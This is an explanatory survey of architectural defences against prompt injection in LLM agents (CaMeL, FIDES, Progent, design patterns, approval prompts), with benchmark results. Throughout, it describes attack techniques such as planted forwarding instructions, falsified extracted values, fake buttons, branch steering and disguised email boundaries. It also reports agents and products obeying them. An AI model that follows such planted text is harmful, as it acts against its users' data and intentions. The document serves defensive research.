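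## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published with Google DeepMind in 2025, has a model write the agent's whole plan before any outside text arrives. Planted text can't add a step to that plan, so CaMeL, unlike a filter, doesn't have to recognise hostile text. When other researchers tested the strictest version on GPT-5.2, it stopped all 108 attacks that used false data, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without CaMeL.

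### One request, step by step

In an example from *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

CaMeL uses two language models. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, something like this:

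```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns the document's name and Bob's address as text, and the interpreter stores them as `name` and `address`. The planner never receives the notes or either value.

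Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's latest password-reset email to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads this sentence. The model may well follow the instruction, but it can't search the mailbox or send anything, so the most it can do is return the wrong text. The program has no line that looks for a reset email, and the planner, which could have written one, never receives the instruction.

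The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return a false address. The program would then send the right document to the wrong person without taking any extra step. Willison proposed the two-model design, which he called Dual LLM, in 2023, and the CaMeL researchers later pointed out this flaw.

Their remedy is to tag every value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The address came from notes that other people can edit, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the tags. An email policy might allow recipients the user already trusts and ask the user about anyone else. The false address passes this check only if it is on the trusted list or the user approves it.

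A false document name may be harder to catch. If the notes name the salary file instead of the project plan, the program fetches the salary file and sends it to Bob, a trusted recipient. The tags prevent this only if they record that Bob may not read that file.

### What the design guarantees

If the planner reads only trusted text and the interpreter works correctly, text in a tool result, however persuasive, can't add a tool call to the plan, reorder the calls or change the conditions under which they run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity.

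The guarantee doesn't cover the values inside the calls. Protecting those values depends on the tags and policies, which someone has to write and maintain, and the CaMeL researchers list this as a limitation. The guarantee also doesn't cover hostile text that a user copies from a website into the request, because the planner reads the request. Finally, it covers only a single agent. Planted text can cross from one agent to another, a problem that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines.

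Formal proofs can make such guarantees more precise. Forbidding every disclosure would be too strict, because an assistant that arranges meetings has to tell people when the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys planted text. The agent is secure if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's data, the attacker could also tell them apart by sending something to the reference agent.

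Suppose the user has authorised the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the calendar, that doesn't count as a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. It would be a leak if the agent also included a password-reset code, which no meeting request would obtain. Dongol proved or refuted this kind of security for 25 small example agents, using computer-checked proofs. The definition covers only leaks, so an agent that deletes a file on a stranger's orders could still satisfy it.

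### CaMeL on AgentDojo

The CaMeL researchers wrote that their design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a later test, which ran AgentDojo on GPT-5.2 with and without CaMeL. Of 935 attacks with ordinary planted instructions, only 0.2%, or about two, succeeded against the undefended agent, so CaMeL had almost none left to prevent. Its strict version still cut the share of tasks completed by 50 percentage points.

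The strict version also tracks indirect influence. If an untrusted value decides which branch of the program runs, CaMeL accounts for that when it checks what happens in the branch. Choi and colleagues also extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer. This may have blocked some harmless replies, so the original CaMeL might complete more tasks.

CaMeL is a poor tradeoff for a recent model facing standard attacks. The reason to use it is to defend against attacks that get past the model's training, such as those an attacker has optimised, and attacks that contain no instruction at all.

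### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data one label for whether to trust it and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label:

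trusted + untrusted → untrusted

readers {Ann, Bob, Cat} + readers {Bob, Cat, Dan} → readers {Bob, Cat}

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the text itself, but everything it does afterward counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions such as payments.

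In AgentDojo tests on GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. Hiding text in variables cut this to 21, and enforcing the policies cut it to zero. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The formal guarantee covers only direct data flows, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something about private data.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

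A fixed plan works for sending Bob a document, but often not for research. For example, a web page may mention a report that cites a court case, and the agent can't plan to read the case before it knows the case exists.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. The table shows how common such tasks are in each part of AgentDojo, and the percentage of all tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack:

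| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84%. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but their basic agent is restricted by the same policies as FIDES.

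The largest losses were in banking and Slack, where more than 40% of tasks are data-dependent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to stop. In travel, by contrast, GPT-4o's trouble with variables probably explains most of the drop to 41%, since OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES.

AgentDojo tasks are short compared with half an hour of research, so the loss on real research could be much larger. Dongol's proofs don't help here either, because they exclude agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes.

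Flexible tasks are also the easiest to attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models, using a language model to revise each attack with only its success rate as feedback. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do whatever an email says, than when the user named the action. MELON and AttriGuard, which rerun the agent to check its tool calls, also had trouble with these flexible tasks.

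Costa and colleagues propose letting the planner learn a little about hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but can't tell the planner to do something else. The answer can also be a choice from a list, which carries at most

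log₂(number of options)

bits of information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a list of eight actions carries three. Few bits don't always mean little harm, since the attacker can pick the worst action on the list. The version of FIDES in the AgentDojo tests didn't restrict answers in this way, so its results don't show how many lost tasks the idea would recover.

### Branches written in advance

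Foerster and colleagues kept the fixed plan for agents that operate a computer through its screen, even though such an agent can't know where a button is until it looks. Their planner writes branches in advance for whatever the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions from the plan, and its answers determine which branch runs. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo.

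In tests on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the protected agent reportedly retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection, the protected version solved 62 within five plans but only 31 (28%) with its first. In real use, something would have to pick the right plan, or the agent would have to undo its failed attempts.

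The reported gain for UI-TARS, a small open model, has the same problem. Of the 339 tasks that scripts could check, the model solved 60 without protection. With protection, it solved 77 when counting the best of three plans, but 51 with only the first plan.

Letting the planner choose one step at a time, as in FIDES, gave similar results but used about 30 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.9 times for plans written in advance.

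An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a routine for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped the attack with one type of banner but not another. A second attack changed the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model gave the wrong place to click. This attack also got past the checks, including one by an independent model. The attacker couldn't add a step to the plan in either case, but a click in the wrong place can still do a lot of damage.

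### Narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend more limited agents, built so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it. They describe six patterns:

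| Pattern | How the agent works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Influence the choice if it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model read each document and return a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
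| Dual LLM | Has a model without tools read outside text for the planner | Falsify the values that model extracts |
| Code, then execute | Writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's request before writing the reply | Influence any action taken before the deletion |

Map-reduce is probably the most useful of these for research. If a separate model reads each web page and returns only a date, a number or a choice from a list, a hostile page can make its own result false but can't affect how the agent reads the other pages. The parsing defence described earlier restricts tool results in a similar way. But a research report also needs explanations and arguments, and a model that combines free text from many pages is exposed to any hostile text it contains.

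### Permissions that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent change its plan but restricts which tool calls it may make. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Progent's permissions cover the details of a call as well as the tool, so an agent might be allowed to message Alice on Slack but nobody else.

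In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list requires summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, so a language model proposes new permissions. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

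Ordinary software compares each proposal with the current permissions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current permissions P allow, new permissions P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new permissions can't allow any call that the old ones didn't, unless a person or a setting approves it. So planted text that fools the language model can't give the agent more access without that approval.

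On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. Shi and colleagues had set the software to approve every request for broader permissions, to imitate a careless user. The formal guarantee gives no protection under that setting, so the 1.0% depends on the language model that writes the permissions resisting manipulation. That model also resisted attacks well in another test. Five defences, including Progent, had stopped nearly all stock attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and Ma and colleagues' revised attacks had some success against all of them except Progent. Their attacker had a small budget and didn't know which defence it faced, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

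*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, which leaves the agent's written answers unprotected, and that people make mistakes when they write permissions by hand.

### False data without a command

Choi and colleagues studied attacks they call agent data injection, in which the planted text contains no instructions. The attacker disguises it as data that the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender.

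The body of an attacker's email can contain text that looks like the end of that email and the start of another from Alice. The mail software treats all of it as body text, but the model may read it as two emails. If the user has asked the agent to act on Alice's messages, the agent then follows the attacker's instructions while appearing to do its job.

The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Tool results often separate fields with quotation marks and brackets, and ordinary software would reject the wrong symbols. When Choi and colleagues used dollar signs instead of quotation marks, GPT-5.2 still accepted the false data 38.8% of the time. Across six models, attacks with the usual imitation succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in this format and 33% to 100% in descriptions of web pages.

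The attacks also worked on real products. Browser agents refer to a page's buttons by number, and a planted product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser were vulnerable to this kind of attack. ChatGPT Atlas resisted it because it gives buttons random labels that an attacker can't predict. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran an attacker's command that seemed to come from a project's maintainer.

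Choi and colleagues then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injections in tool results | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | Plans before reading | 40.7 |
| Random field names | Makes the format hard to imitate | 28.7 |
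| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from outside text | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal | Adds tags and policies | 23.1 |
| Progent | Limits tool calls | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0 |

Separating the planner from outside text roughly halved the attack success rate. In the attacks that still succeeded, as with Bob's false address, the quarantined model extracted a wrong value and the program used it.

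CaMeL's policies should have caught many of these, but the normal version contained a bug. Values lost their untrusted tag when the quarantined model extracted them from a tool result, which is the step that finds Bob's address. The 23.1% therefore reflects the bug more than the design, though it also shows that the design's guarantees depend on the code that enforces them.

The strict version's perfect score may overstate how well it protects the agent, because an agent that completes 36.5% of its tasks will sometimes fail before the false data can matter. Random field names and Progent stopped fewer attacks but kept utility at 83.3% and 81.4%, so they may be more practical where an occasional error is tolerable. Random names didn't help when the attacker added a false item to a list that the agent used as a whole, such as a fake payment among payments it was adding up.

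Tags also help with the altered invoice that measures of influence fail to catch. CaMeL would record that the account number came from an email, and a policy could hold the payment until the user confirms it, though this would also delay payment of genuine invoices.

### Taking tools away, or asking a person

Sometimes an agent can do without a dangerous tool. Dongol proves that an agent is secure against leaks, in the sense defined above, if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call. In the mailbox example, an agent asked only for a summary would lose its ability to send mail as it opened the first message, so it could not follow the stranger's instruction to forward the reset email. An agent that loses the tool only after reading a hostile message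 has already had a chance to obey it. An agent that must reply to what it reads can't work this way, so a person may have to approve the reply.

Approval gives better protection when it covers only the exact message the person approved. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the software treats this as permission to send the next email, whatever it contains. A planted instruction can make the agent email her private data first, which uses up the permission, so her reply never goes out. If the permission covers only her reply, the software blocks the email containing her private data.

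The approval requests that Choi and colleagues saw in real products were often too vague. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm a click but didn't identify the button. The coding agents showed the command along with reasoning based on the false data, so the request appeared to confirm that a maintainer had recommended the command. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a human reviewer but gave the correct reason for only one.

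There is little direct evidence on how well people review such requests. When a person reviewed Progent's initial permissions and every later expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. But this was careful review in a security test, so it doesn't show how much a busy user would catch. Choi and colleagues argue that users would probably approve the requests they saw, but didn't test this on users.

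The usual worry about approval requests is fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged. Asking less often should help. Only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo needed approval, though a long research task in which the agent keeps finding new sources could need far more. A good request would also show the user what to check. For Bob's document, it could show the file, the full address and the fact that the address came from notes other people can edit.
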